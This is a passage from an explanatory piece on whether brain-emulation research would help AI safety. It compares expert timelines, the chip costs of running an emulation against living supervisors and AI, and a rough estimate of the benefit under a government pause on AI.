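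The same commenter nevertheless defends mapping the brain's connections. In this account, the cortex runs a fairly uniform learning algorithm, which is the part most useful for building AGI. Innate drives such as compassion and loneliness come from a few thousand small groups of neurons elsewhere. Researchers carefully characterise about ten of these groups a year, so covering them all would take centuries. Researchers could use wiring maps to choose which groups to study first, which could help people design an AI with kinder motives without making it much more capable.

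The post's author replied that people have often promised a lot of safety for a little extra AI progress, usually with bad results, and that funders can't reliably tell the good cases from the bad. The commenter thought a poor record was a reason to examine each proposal more carefully, not to reject them all. The two agreed that an organisation trying to build true human emulations would probably do harm. They disagreed only about mapping, which by itself wouldn't produce an emulation.

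The size of the effect is uncertain. djbinder estimates that spending $100 million on emulation would bring AGI forward by about a day, because neuroscience has contributed so little to recent AI. The *net harmful* post counters that little has passed from brains to AI because emulation research hasn't got very far. Both may be right, since a modest grant today could be almost harmless while a project close to success could be dangerous. But if AGI arrives decades before any project gets that close, emulation research will have had little chance to raise or lower the risk.

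### When human emulation might arrive

As djbinder reads them, experts expect human brain emulation in the mid-2040s at the earliest, if AGI doesn't come first. Most of them mean a model that runs for a few seconds, which would be no use as an AI safety researcher.

Schons estimates that human brain emulation will arrive in the late 2040s and cost tens of billions of dollars. This optimistic estimate assumes researchers first succeed with an animal that has fewer than a million neurons, and Schons adds that the human date could slip by 20 to 50 years. The Allen Institute also estimates that it will take a few decades, but one of its investigators co-wrote the 2025 report, so its estimate is hardly independent. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on brain emulation. They list easier alignment among the motives for the work. Schons started out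 with that motive but is now less sure of it because AI is developing so fast.

AGI will probably come before emulation. djbinder expects AGI within 20 years, and probably within five to ten, which would make emulation too late to help. But if AGI took the full 20 years, it would arrive in about 2046, around when the earliest estimates put the first human emulation.

AI could also speed up emulation research. It already traces neurons through microscope images, which once took enormous human labour. Schons doubts that AI will bring similar gains across the whole process, because much of it involves handling tissue, and chemical reactions limit how fast that can be done.

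djbinder has estimated how long the work would take even with a superintelligent AI in charge. Finding the rules by which neurons change would take three to 12 months, partly because neurons grown in a laboratory need one to three months to mature. Testing the method on a mouse would take another two to four months, and so would scanning and reconstructing a human brain. The total is seven to 20 months. A very lucky project might finish in six, but emulations would still miss the first months after AGI, when people might need them most.

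### What an emulation would cost to run

According to djbinder, each emulation would need 10,000 to 40,000 chips equivalent to Nvidia's H100, a processor widely used for AI. It would need that many because the chips have to hold the current state of about 170 trillion synapses in memory. At $2 per chip per hour, each emulation would cost $20,000 to $80,000 an hour.

That is the price of an hour on the clock. The chips could run the emulation at normal human speed or, at best, about five times faster, so the price of a day's work depends on the speed:

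| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips (H100-equivalents) | 10,000 | 20,000 | 40,000 |
| Cost per clock hour | $20,000 | $40,000 | $80,000 |
| Eight hours of work at normal speed | $160,000 | $320,000 | $640,000 |
| Eight hours of work at five times normal speed | $32,000 | $64,000 | $128,000 |

A senior professional at $200 an hour would cost $1,600 for the same day, so even at top speed an emulation would cost 20 to 80 times as much as a living person. An AI would cost less than either. By djbinder's estimate, the 20,000 chips in the middle case could run 1,250 to 2,500 copies of a leading AI model at once.

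Schons also says a human brain would need about 20,000 processors, but assumes a simpler model of each neuron. djbinder assumes more detailed neurons and saves computation by updating synapses only when a signal arrives. Nobody has shown that this works at such a scale. In 2024, researchers at Fudan University simulated 86 billion simplified neurons on 14,000 processors. The simulation ran at 1/120th of real speed, so eight hours of a person's life would take 40 days to simulate.

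Chips will probably be much cheaper by the 2040s. If prices fell a hundredfold, running an emulation for eight hours at normal speed would cost between $1,600 and $6,400, and emulations might begin to compete with living professionals. They still wouldn't compete with AI, which would run on the same cheap chips. Engineers might also train a smaller network to imitate the emulation, but it could lose the traits that made the person worth emulating.

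Emulations would therefore have to do work that requires a human mind but that living people can't do well enough. Supervising AI is the most obvious example, because a supervisor who thinks five times as fast could review more of what an AI does. But for the price of one emulation, even at full speed, an organisation could hire at least 20 living supervisors. They would also bring different points of view, though they couldn't match the emulation's speed on a task that one mind has to follow from start to finish.

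### If governments paused AI

The objections from timing and cost both assume that AI development continues. If governments halted it, emulation researchers would have time to catch up, and emulations wouldn't have to compete with AI that keeps improving. djbinder considers this the strongest argument for funding emulation now and has tried to quantify it.

Suppose emulation takes *T* months to develop after AGI arrives, and the pause has a constant chance *h* of collapsing each month. Finishing Δ months sooner helps only if the pause would have collapsed during those Δ months. This has a probability of roughly *h*Δe^(−*hT*), which is highest when *h* = 1/*T*. Finishing sooner therefore helps little if the pause is so fragile that it would collapse long before the emulations were ready, or so stable that it would last until they were ready anyway.

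djbinder takes *T* as 12 months and assumes that $100 million spent today would save 0.3 months. The highest possible probability is then 0.3 ÷ (2.718 × 12), or about 0.9%, which djbinder lowers to 0.3% because the timing is unlikely to be ideal. The next step is to multiply by a 1% chance that a pause happens and emulations are useful, and by an assumed ten-percentage-point cut in existential risk if they arrive in time. The $100 million would then reduce the risk by 0.0003 percentage points.

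The 1% and the ten points are guesses, and the estimated benefit is proportional to each. Someone who gave a useful pause a 20% chance would estimate a benefit 20 times as large, or 0.006 percentage points. The benefit is also proportional to the time saved, which djbinder puts at only 0.3 months because an advanced AI could quickly redo most of what researchers achieve before it arrives.
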